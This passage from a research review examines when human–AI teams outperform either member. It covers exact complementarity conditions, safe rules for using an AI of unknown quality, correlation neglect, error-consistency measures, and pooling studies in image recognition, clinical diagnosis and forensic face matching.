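Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, drop that assumption and give an exact condition in terms of individual decisions. They code each case with three digits, for the human's unaided judgement, the AI's output and the final decision, in that order. Each digit is 1 for right or 0 for wrong. For example, 101 means the human was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. P(101) is the share of cases with that code.

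The team is more accurate than the AI if and only if

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

and more accurate than the human if and only if

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

Complementarity requires both.

The left-hand sides measure what the team gains and loses when its members disagree. In the comparison with the AI, P(101) is the share of cases in which the team rightly overrules the AI, and P(010) is the share in which it wrongly does so. In the comparison with the human, P(011) is the share in which the AI's answer corrects a human mistake, and P(100) is the share in which a wrong AI answer replaces a right human one.

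The right-hand side, which is the same in both, covers cases where the two members agreed but the team decided differently. P(110) is the share of cases where both members were right and the team was wrong, and P(001) is the share where both members were wrong and the team was right.

The formulas come from subtracting a member's accuracy from the team's. The team's accuracy is the share of codes that end in 1, and the AI's accuracy is the share with 1 in the middle. The codes 011 and 111 count toward both and cancel, which leaves the four terms of the formula. The difference between the two sides therefore equals the team's lead over the AI.

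In the earlier 1,000-case table, the team that scored 88% kept all 720 shared right answers and corrected none of the shared mistakes, so the right-hand side is zero. It had 50 cases of 101, 20 of 010, 110 of 011 and 30 of 100. Its lead over the AI is 50 − 20 = 30 cases, and its lead over the human is 110 − 30 = 80 cases. Suppose the AI's advice had also made the person doubt themselves, so that they abandoned 40 of the shared right answers and corrected 5 of the shared mistakes. The right-hand side would then be 35 cases, and the team would have 845 right answers, more than the human's 800 but fewer than the AI's 850.

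The condition is simpler when the AI is the more accurate member and the team never departs from an answer that both members gave. The team then achieves complementarity if and only if more than half of the decisions that overrule the AI are right. Campagner and colleagues call this Human Correction. In the earlier example, both teams overruled the AI 70 times. The team that scored 88% was right in 50 of those cases, and the team that scored 82% was right in 20.

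A person can pass this test without overruling the AI often. Someone who overrules it ten times and is right six times raises the score from 850 to 852. If the human is the more accurate member, the equivalent test is whether the human was wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagreed and the final decision followed the AI.

Beating the AI is harder than it may seem from studies of "appropriate reliance", which usually means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a person accepts 75 of the 130 answers that only the AI has right, and rejects the AI's answer in 50 of the 80 cases that only the human has right. The person chooses correctly more often than not in both kinds of case, but overrules the AI wrongly 55 times and rightly 50 times, so the team scores 845, five fewer than the AI alone. When the AI is the more accurate member, overruling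 it would be a mistake more often than a correction, so a person has to be more selective than this for the team to beat the AI.

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven clinical datasets, and it held in three. The condition doesn't explain why a team passes or fails. Checking it requires the true answers and a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's output, which many studies of advice don't collect. When both are available, the condition separates two faults that a single accuracy figure would combine: choosing the wrong side when the person and the AI disagree, and abandoning answers on which they agreed.

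Campagner and colleagues say the theorem of Peng and colleagues is about rules that use only the members' overall accuracy. The theorem is stronger, because it covers rules that use a calibrated probability for every case. The important difference is that Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on anything about the case, including what a doctor notices on a second look.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

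People often have to decide how much to rely on an AI system before they have any record of how they perform together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a limit on how correlated the errors of a human and an AI can be for the team to outperform both, but their formula is an approximation for accuracy near chance and may not hold for more accurate agents. Byun and Wilder's safe rule lets a person use an AI of unknown quality without doing worse, on average, than they would alone, and they give an exact condition for when such a rule exists.

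Their condition is

γ < δ · Var(φH|θ) / Var(φH)

The table explains each symbol and gives it an invented value. The quantity to estimate might be the effect of a treatment in a planned experiment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The true value, which varies from case to case | Variance 100 |
| φH | The person's estimate, scaled to be the best one they can make from what they know | |
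| Var(φH) | Variance of the person's estimates across all cases | 60 |
| Var(φH\|θ) | Variance of the person's estimates across cases with the same true value, meaning their noise | 24 |
| φAI | The AI's estimate | Variance 50 |
| δ | The lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the true value that the person thinks possible | 30 |
| γ | The highest covariance between the human's and the AI's errors that the person thinks possible | Varies |

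With these values, the person has a mean squared error of 40 alone, and γ must be below 30 × 24/60 = 12. If it is, the person can add a small multiple of the AI's estimate to their own and be certain of an improvement on average. The largest improvement that this method can guarantee is

(δ · Var(φH|θ) / Var(φH) − γ)² / Var(φAI)

which here is (12 − γ)²/50:

| Highest possible error covariance γ | Guaranteed reduction in mean squared error |
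|---|---|
| −6 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 |
| 12 or more | None |

The guarantee shrinks quickly once errors can be positively correlated. It also depends on how much the person knows. For an expert whose estimates have a variance of 90, only 10% of which is noise, the limit on γ falls from 12 to 3. Byun and Wilder see this dependence on the person's weakness as a shift from complementarity towards automation.

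Equivalently, the AI's estimate must have a higher covariance with the truth than with the person's estimate. If the AI's estimates follow the person's more closely than they follow the truth, a high estimate from the AI is a sign that the person's own estimate is too high, and the best response is to move away from the AI's estimate. Someone who knew the AI's quality could benefit from doing that, but someone who doesn't know which way to move can't safely move in either direction.

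Byun and Wilder extend the method to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund an experiment. The person uses both estimates to work out cautious lower and upper limits on the chance of success. They fund the experiment if the lower limit justifies the cost, reject it if the upper limit doesn't, and otherwise follow their own judgement. The AI's estimate can therefore change the decision only when the change is safe at every level of AI quality that the person considers possible.

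This model is demanding because people have to know how noisy their own estimates are and how closely the AI's estimates follow theirs. They can measure how closely the AI's estimates follow theirs by comparing the two sets, without waiting for the true values, but they need a record of their own performance to measure their noise.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People may not combine estimates this carefully. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study the effects of correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's output as entirely new information when it partly rests on evidence the person has already used.

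One of their examples shows how much can depend on whether a second judgement adds new evidence. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Based on either flag alone, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their judgements are independent given the patient's true condition, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor and always flags the same patients, the chance is still 6.5% after both flags. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation in that case will believe that the patient probably has the disease, and will usually be wrong.

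For numerical estimates, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of small pieces of evidence. The person and the AI each see part of it. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person also has. They measure ability by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an agent's errors. If the person and the AI are equally precise, λ equals the correlation between their errors.

The person in this model knows how precise the AI is and weights its estimate accordingly, but assumes that there is no overlap. Let τH and τA be the precision of the person's and the AI's evidence, let τ0 be the precision of what anyone could guess before looking at the case, and let T be the sum of all three. The person's expected squared error with the AI's help is

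1/T + 2λτA/T²

If all the AI's evidence were new, the error would be 1/T. The rest of the error comes from overlap, both because the AI adds less information and because the person counts some evidence twice.

With τ0 and τH both set to 1, the person's error alone is 0.5. The table shows how precise the AI must be, as a multiple of the person's precision, for the team to beat both members:

| Overlap λ | Below this AI precision, the person is better off alone | Above this AI precision, the AI alone is best | Range where the team beats both |
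|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | None | 3.11 | 0 to 3.11 |
| 0.45 | None | 1.55 | 0 to 1.55 |
| 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.68 to 1.10 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

More overlap narrows the useful range from both ends. Even a weak AI helps if less than half of its evidence is already familiar to the person, but it makes the person less accurate if more than half is. For example, at an overlap of 0.67 and an AI precision of 0.3, the person's error rises from 0.500 to 0.511. The AI's output still contains some new information, so someone who allowed for the overlap could have used it to reduce the error to 0.491.

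At the upper end, the AI is so precise that the harm from the person's double counting outweighs the benefit of their own evidence. With these values for τ0 and τH, complementarity is impossible at any level of AI ability once the overlap exceeds 0.75.

In this model, a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, so correlation neglect is the only cause of the upper limit. Amin and colleagues infer that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI systems keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. But an AI system in their model improves by using more of the evidence available to it, and if it has used all of that evidence before reaching the upper limit, the team remains the best option.

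They also argue that λ should stay roughly constant as AI systems improve, because a system that draws more evidence from the same pool picks up familiar and unfamiliar pieces in fixed proportions. New sensors or data sources would change λ. Training an AI system to predict what people miss would also change it, and they recommend this as a way to reduce the overlap. Their thresholds are exact only within the model, and they leave measuring λ in real tasks to later work.

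## Measurements of how far human and machine errors overlap

Researchers measure how far human and machine errors overlap by giving people and models the same cases and recording who was right on each. Counting how often they are both right or both wrong isn't enough, because two accurate agents will both be right on most cases by chance. Two agents with 95% accuracy are both right on at least 90% of cases, even if they never get the same case wrong.

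### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, a measure that allows for chance agreement. It applies Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement between raters, to whether each agent's answer was right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two agents agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. In the earlier 1,000-case table, the human and the AI are both right on 720 cases and both wrong on 70, so observed agreement is 0.79. Expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so κ is (0.79 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.28.

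A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that the two agents fail on exactly the same cases. If the two agents are equally accurate, κ equals the error correlation φ. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ can then also be read as a rate of copying. A κ of 0.28 is what you would see if one agent copied the other on 28% of cases and answered independently on the rest.

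κ is harder to interpret when one agent is much more accurate. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI system 95% of the time, and the person also fails on every case that the AI gets wrong. The person can't correct a single AI error, yet κ is only 0.35. Between two agents who are both 80% accurate, the same κ would mean that each is right on 52% of the other's errors. A low κ is therefore weak evidence of opportunity unless the two accuracies are similar.

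κ also can't show whether anyone could tell which agent is right. If the human and the AI in the 1,000-case table swapped all their answers, κ would still be 0.28. Even a κ of zero would tell a radiologist only that many of a classifier's errors are ones she could correct, and not which of their disagreements those are.

### People and image classifiers

The 2020 experiments tested sixteen convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. In one set of 1,280 images, each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The table gives κ for three kinds of pair on these images. The last column shows what each κ would mean if each agent were wrong on 20% of cases, a rate assumed to make the values easier to compare.

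| Pair | κ | Share of one agent's errors that the other gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 | 54% |
| A person and ResNet-50, a widely used network | 0.068 | 75% |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system | 0.711 | 23% |

At equal accuracy, a person would have been a far better check on either network than the other network. Differences in design did little to reduce the overlap between networks' errors. The highest κ in the experiments was 0.793, on line drawings, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from another family. On the images with mixed shapes and textures, newer networks' errors overlapped with people's no more than those of AlexNet, a 2012 network that had a κ of 0.080 with people.

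A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, but they still made errors on different images than people did.

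On five of the seventeen sets of altered images, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, where the models were more accurate than people, the more accurate models' errors were no more human-like than those of the less accurate ones.

Some of the gap between people and machines in these experiments may come from the measure, κ. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracy, while a person and a model often don't, which limits how high κ can be for that pair. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 after 400 trials, which is roughly the size of the human-machine gap in the 2021 experiments. When they reanalysed the published data with confidence intervals, the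 general difference between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for vision models trained on images from across the web, found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. If a person and a model were each wrong on 20% of cases, the person would correctly answer 68% of the cases the model got wrong at κ = 0.15, and 44% at κ = 0.45.

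Vision-language models, which take both images and text, make the most human-like errors. But Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that no model comes close to the consistency between two people. Two other comparisons suggest that differences remain in more complex tasks:

- *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared errors on six tests of reading charts and graphs. Every model's errors were much less like people's than the consistency of people's own errors would allow. The models included GPT-4V, which is now several generations old.
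- *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) examined descriptions of scenes and found that multimodal language models can still rely on different parts of an image than people do.

### Unfamiliar and hostile images

A team meant to catch unusual failures needs to know how the overlap between human and machine errors changes when conditions get worse. Xu, Dickens and colleagues regrouped the 2021 images by how far each distortion lowered people's accuracy. Researchers had usually compared distortions by technical settings, such as the amount of blur, but the same setting can make one kind of image slightly harder to recognise and another unrecognisable.

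Under some mild distortions (reduced contrast, or only fine detail left in the image), people became less accurate but their errors became slightly more consistent with one another, because they failed on the same difficult images. This consistency fell sharply under the most extreme distortions, where people were guessing. Of the two main families of image classifier, one made the more human-like errors under moderate distortion and the other did under severe distortion. A κ measured on clear images, or averaged over many distortions, may therefore poorly predict how a team will fail when a camera degrades.

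On mildly distorted images, several models also gave the same wrong answer as a person nearly as often as another person did. κ can't measure this because it depends only on whether each answer was right.

An attacker can also alter an image so slightly that a person sees nothing odd but a classifier names the wrong object. Researchers call these images adversarial examples. Because they are designed to fool the classifier but not the person, they offer the clearest opportunity for a human check. A second classifier is less useful, since Geirhos and colleagues note that an image that fools one model typically fools others.

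Training a network to resist such attacks can introduce other weaknesses. In the 2021 experiments, networks trained more strongly this way performed worse on randomly degraded images, and rotating images by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. A κ measured on ordinary images cannot predict how a team would do against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the images. An attacker who knows that a person is checking may also look for images that fool both the person and the network.

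### Forecasts and survey experiments

For numerical predictions, the equivalent measure is the correlation between the sizes of the two agents' errors. Byun and Wilder's rule for safely using an AI system of unknown quality requires this correlation to be low. They measured it between people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models on two datasets. One, ForecastBench, contains 7,383 human forecasts on questions from prediction markets and time series. The other contains people's and models' predictions of effect sizes in 43 survey experiments from TESS, an American social-science programme.

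The errors were positively correlated on both ForecastBench (0.963) and TESS (0.216). Byun and Wilder then tried prompts intended to make the model's errors differ from people's, such as instructions to focus on factors others may have missed. The table compares the ordinary prompt with two others, one with instructions to use contrarian reasoning and one with instructions to predict and correct human errors. The last two columns give the mean squared error of the human forecasts after the best possible rescaling and of Byun and Wilder's combination of human and model.

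| Data and prompt | Error correlation | Model's error | Human's error, rescaled | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| ForecastBench, correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| TESS, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| TESS, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |
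| TESS, correct human errors | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.00524 | 0.00520 |

Only the contrarian prompt on TESS produced a negative correlation. That prompt made the model less accurate but improved the combination. Adding the model reduced the human error by about 3% with the ordinary prompt and about 6% with the contrarian prompt. This fits the theory that a weaker partner can add more if its mistakes are different, although gains this small from 43 experiments may not hold up on new data. Asking the model to correct human errors on TESS made it more accurate but made the combination slightly worse.

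The ForecastBench correlation of 0.963 may overstate how far the model duplicates what people know. Before rescaling, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514. If outcomes are coded as 0 or 1, answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the raw human forecasts were less accurate than forecasts made with no information. Errors on such questions can also be correlated without any shared reasoning. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors are identical on every question.

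### Whether models' mistakes grow more alike

Using a second language model to check the first becomes less effective if models increasingly make the same mistakes. κ alone is not enough to measure this when questions have several possible answers, because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Whether the wrong answers match matters to a team, because different answers give it a reason to look again.

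Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and can also use the probability each model gives to each option. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with both right on 60 and both wrong on 20. Their κ is 0.52 whichever wrong answers they choose. Their CAPA is 0.33 if they choose the same wrong answer on 8 of the 20, and 0.58 if they do so on all 20.

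One study used CAPA to compare the mistakes of 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

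Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result by asking how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

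Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying design. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

This measure shows only what two models answer when both are wrong, not how often that happens. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the trend. If the key is wrong and two accurate models both give the true answer, they count as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. The size of this effect in either study is unclear, but Geirhos and colleagues report that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, the standard image collection, are wrong.

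When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. As a result, judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, as Kim and colleagues found. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

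Both studies used models available by mid-2025. Neither included human answers, so they can't show whether models are also becoming more like people. On the AI-safety tasks described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between humans and models than between a pair of models. If that difference persists as models become more alike, adding a person becomes more valuable relative to adding a second model, even though the opportunity to improve on a single model shrinks as models get better.

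### Where differences and overlap come from

Training data appears to affect how similar image classifiers' errors are more than design does. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn the same shortcuts from the same data. A shortcut is a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, such as a green field behind a cow. If so, two networks of the same design trained on very different images should make less similar errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. The researchers' results supported this prediction.

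People learn to recognise objects from a lifetime of varied experience, so they are less likely than networks to pick up the shortcuts in any one collection of images. People also rely mostly on shape, while standard networks rely heavily on texture. This helps explain why κ between people and networks was so low on images whose shape and texture indicated different objects.

The other main source of difference is exclusive information, meaning something useful that only one side knows, such as what a patient tells a radiologist. Taking information away from a model doesn't give it anything that people lack. When Byun and Wilder restricted the context that the model received for ForecastBench questions, the correlation between its errors and people's barely changed, from 0.963 to 0.967.

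Human and machine errors overlap more when cases are hard for both and when models learn mistakes from human-made labels. If researchers use similar labels as the answer key, they will score those mistakes as correct. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains misconceptions.

Some evidence suggests that learning from human text also makes a model's errors on images more human-like. In the 2021 experiments, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, made some of the most human-like errors. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images with mostly machine-generated labels, was very accurate but did poorly on error consistency. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human text, because the two models also differed in design, and further tests showed that neither CLIP's design alone nor its use of text alone explained its results.

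Human errors in these comparisons also depend on the experiment. Geirhos and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with simple networks fair, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. A radiologist who studies a scan for several minutes may fail on different cases from someone who glimpses a photograph, so the κ values for image recognition can't replace measurements of professionals at work.

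## Studies that pool judgements made independently

Pooling studies test whether a formula can determine which agent to believe when a person and an AI system answer separately and disagree. Measures of error overlap don't show this. Researchers usually set the formula's weights on some cases with known answers and test it on the rest. Many of these studies need no new participants, because researchers can take people's answers from an earlier experiment and run a model on the same cases.

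### Multiplying probabilities by a person's record

A vote can't improve on the better of two members. If one vote has more weight than the other, it wins every disagreement, so the team simply repeats that member's answers. Kerrigan and two colleagues avoid this problem by using how confident the AI is on each case. In their method, described by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, the person gives only a label, while the classifier gives a probability for every possible label. The formula multiplies each of these probabilities by how often this person gives this label when that class is the true one. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

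P(true class is j) = qᵢⱼpⱼ / Σₖ qᵢₖpₖ

Here i is the label the person gave, pⱼ is the classifier's probability for class j, and qᵢⱼ is the share of class-j cases that the person labels i.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist says "tumour" for 90% of scans that show one and for 20% of healthy scans. She says "tumour" for a scan that the classifier gives a 30% chance of showing one.

| | Tumour | Healthy |
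|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| How often she says "tumour" for this class | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Rescaled | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The classifier alone would have called the scan healthy, but the pooled answer is "tumour". It would have been "healthy" if the classifier's probability of a tumour had been below 18%. When she says "healthy", the pooled answer is "tumour" only if that probability is above 89%, because she rarely misses a tumour. Her record with each label therefore determines how sure the classifier must be to outweigh her.

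The formula requires calibrated probabilities, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. If the classifier gave scans like this one a 5% chance of showing a tumour when 30% of them did, the pooled probability would be only 19% and the team would miss the tumour. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore first adjust all the classifier's probabilities with a single number that makes them more or less extreme. They also tested the effect of calibration by changing a classifier's confidence without changing its labels. When the classifier was very overconfident, the team's error rate approached the classifier's, and when it was very underconfident, the team's error rate approached the human's. With good calibration, the team made fewer errors than either.

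The formula also assumes that the two judgements are independent once the true class is fixed. Kerrigan and colleagues doubt that this holds exactly, but the dependence in their data appeared weak. They tested the method on two collections of images that people had labelled online:

| Images | Human error | Classifier error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, 10 classes | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
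| ImageNet-16H, 16 classes, distorted images | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

Adding a less accurate classifier removed more than a third of the human errors in both collections. The classifiers, ResNet-164 and VGG-19, are designs from the mid-2010s, so these error rates are out of date.

With only ten labelled images, the method found a combination that outperformed both the person and the classifier, because the researchers started by assuming that the person was about as accurate as the classifier had been in training. But the method needed the classifier's probabilities. When the researchers used only its labels, they found no useful combination on CIFAR-10H. Replacing the person with a second model often gave no improvement over the better model. The researchers suspect this was because the two models' predictions were too similar.

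Each participant labelled only a small part of a collection, so the researchers built the "human" in these results by picking one person's label at random for each image. Fitting the formula to each participant separately gave similar results.

### How close in accuracy the members must be

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuller model that also uses the person's confidence and estimates how strongly the two members' judgements are correlated. In the experiment, 145 people gave 28,997 labels to 4,800 distorted images and rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same images.

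The researchers compared pairs by the correlation between the underlying scores that each member gives to the possible labels. The correlation was about 0.4 for a person with a classifier, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. Because it is a correlation between scores, it isn't directly comparable with the error correlation φ.

They also use "complementarity" in a different sense, for a mixed pair that beats both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This is usually harder than beating a single person and a single classifier, because two members of the same kind tend to do better than one. This standard is also useful to an organisation that has one person on a task and must choose between adding a classifier and a second person. Adding a classifier less accurate than the person was sometimes better than adding a second person, although a person paired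 with AlexNet, a network from 2012, didn't always beat two people.

The model shows how far apart the two accuracies can be. Let d be the average gap between the score a member gives to the right label and the score it gives to a wrong one, divided by the standard deviation of its scores. If two members' scores are equally noisy and have correlation ρ, the pair has

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

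The researchers used correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair (a person and a classifier), 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers. Suppose there are only two possible labels and each person is right 85% of the time. With those correlations, the mixed pair beats both other pairs only if the classifier's accuracy is between about 79% and 93%. If the person's and the classifier's scores were uncorrelated, the range would be about 69% to 99%. Steyvers and colleagues found a similarly narrow range in 320 comparisons that varied the classifiers, their training and the image distortion.

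Confidence scores made the mixed pairs more accurate. On the least distorted images, the pair was right 89.5% of the time when the model used only the two labels, and 93.3% when it also used both members' confidence and their typical errors for each class. On the most distorted images, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 74.8%. The classifier's confidence contributed most, but the person's also helped and is easy to collect, since a participant only has to choose between low, medium and high.

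### Diagnoses from physicians and language models

Most pooling studies use tasks with a few fixed options, but a doctor naming a disease has thousands to choose from, and two people may write the same diagnosis in different words. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to pool such answers. The data came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on vignettes, short written cases that give symptoms, medical history and test results. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers to 2,133 vignettes. Each answer was a single diagnosis or a ranked list of diagnoses.

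The researchers gave the same vignettes to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses in order. They then combined the answers in three steps:

1. They matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that groups synonyms under one code. Matching words exactly worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a language-processing model picked the entry closest in meaning.
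2. They used a fifth of the cases to set weights, with a separate weight for each model and one weight shared by all physicians, many of whom had answered only a few cases. A member's weight grew each time it was right, and grew more when others were wrong.
3. They gave each diagnosis a score of the member's weight divided by the rank at which that member had listed it, and added up the scores across members.

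For example, suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, and a model with a weight of 1.3 lists heart failure first and pulmonary embolism second. Pulmonary embolism scores 1 + 1.3/2 = 1.65 and heart failure scores 1.3, so pulmonary embolism comes first in the pooled list.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician's answers still improved every model's results. Adding any model also generally improved the physicians' results. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. A physician's answers helped the weakest model most and the best model least.

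The physicians could help because they often had the right diagnosis when a model didn't. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place. The two ends of these ranges appear to belong to the same two models, because they give nearly the same share of cases that both members missed whichever member one starts from. That makes it possible to estimate opportunity and risk, counting an answer as right if the correct diagnosis is anywhere on the list:

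| | Model with fewest misses | Model with most misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses the diagnosis | 34% | 54% |
| Physician lists it in those cases | 30% | 38% |
| Opportunity (only the physician lists it) | 10% | 21% |
| Risk (only the model lists it) | 25% | 15% |
| Both miss it | 24% | 33% |

The physician's miss rate was 49%, so the correlation φ between the physician's errors and each model's errors is about 0.3. Groups of five physicians caught more of the models' misses than a single physician did, listing the right diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed.

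Under the scoring rule, a physician's first choice easily gets onto the pooled list of five. In a pair, that choice outranks the model's fifth choice as long as the model's weight is less than five times the physician's. Getting the right diagnosis into first place is harder. An ensemble of all five models, for example, clearly beat each single model at including the right diagnosis in its top five, but only about matched the best model at ranking it first.

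The large number of possible diagnoses also helped. Members who are right name the same disease, so their scores add up, but SNOMED CT lists more than 83,000 disorders, and members who are wrong will often name different ones. Zöller and colleagues found that two models shared a wrong first choice more often than a model and a physician did. A wrong diagnosis that several models share can rise to the top of a list pooled only from models, but a physician is less likely than another model to add to its score.

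The gain may be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors choose vignettes partly for their teaching value, so the set may exclude very rare or difficult cases and contain too few of the simple ones that doctors see every day. Zöller and colleagues therefore think the improvement they measured is probably an upper bound. They also didn't study whether better diagnoses would lead to better treatment. The comparison may also understate the physicians' accuracy, because the models always had five chances to list the right diagnosis, while a physician could stop after one.

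The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so they are now several generations old. The table suggests that the gain might shrink with better models. The model with fewer misses left fewer errors for a physician to correct, and the physician also corrected a smaller share of them, so opportunity was half as large. If a newer model missed 10% of diagnoses and a physician still caught 30% of those, opportunity would be 3%.

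### Matching faces

Forensic face examiners compare two photographs and judge whether they show the same person, sometimes as evidence in court. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested examiners, students and other groups alongside four algorithms built between 2015 and 2017. The newest algorithm scored above the median examiner. Phillips explained in Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners* that two examiners together were more accurate than one, but one examiner with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners. Forensic laboratories didn't combine examiners and algorithms in real cases at the time.

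A later analysis, *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), examined individual pairings of a person with an algorithm and found that many gained no accuracy. Seventy-three people, including 27 forensic examiners, had rated how sure they were that each of 84 pairs of photographs showed the same face. The researchers converted an algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged them with each person's ratings. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair of photographs gets a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

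The algorithm alone scored 0.947. Averaging its judgements with each person's in turn gave a mean score of 0.962, but 18 of the 73 combinations scored below the algorithm alone, the worst at 0.874. The closer a person's accuracy was to the algorithm's, the more the combination gained. Everyone who was more accurate than the algorithm improved its score, as did many less accurate people whose scores were within about 0.092 of the algorithm's. Beyond that, combining usually made the result worse.

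The same analysis of the 2018 data, from 184 people and 20 difficult pairs of photographs, gave a less favourable result. The algorithm alone scored 0.958. Combining people's judgements with the algorithm's gave a higher median score, 0.969, but a lower mean, 0.944, because some combinations did very badly.

A much weaker partner does harm when it gets equal weight, as the theory of averaging predicts. Phillips and colleagues proposed keeping equal weights but combining the two answers only when the person and the algorithm are similarly accurate, and otherwise using the algorithm's answer. This rule raised the mean to 0.969 in the first test and 0.975 in the second.

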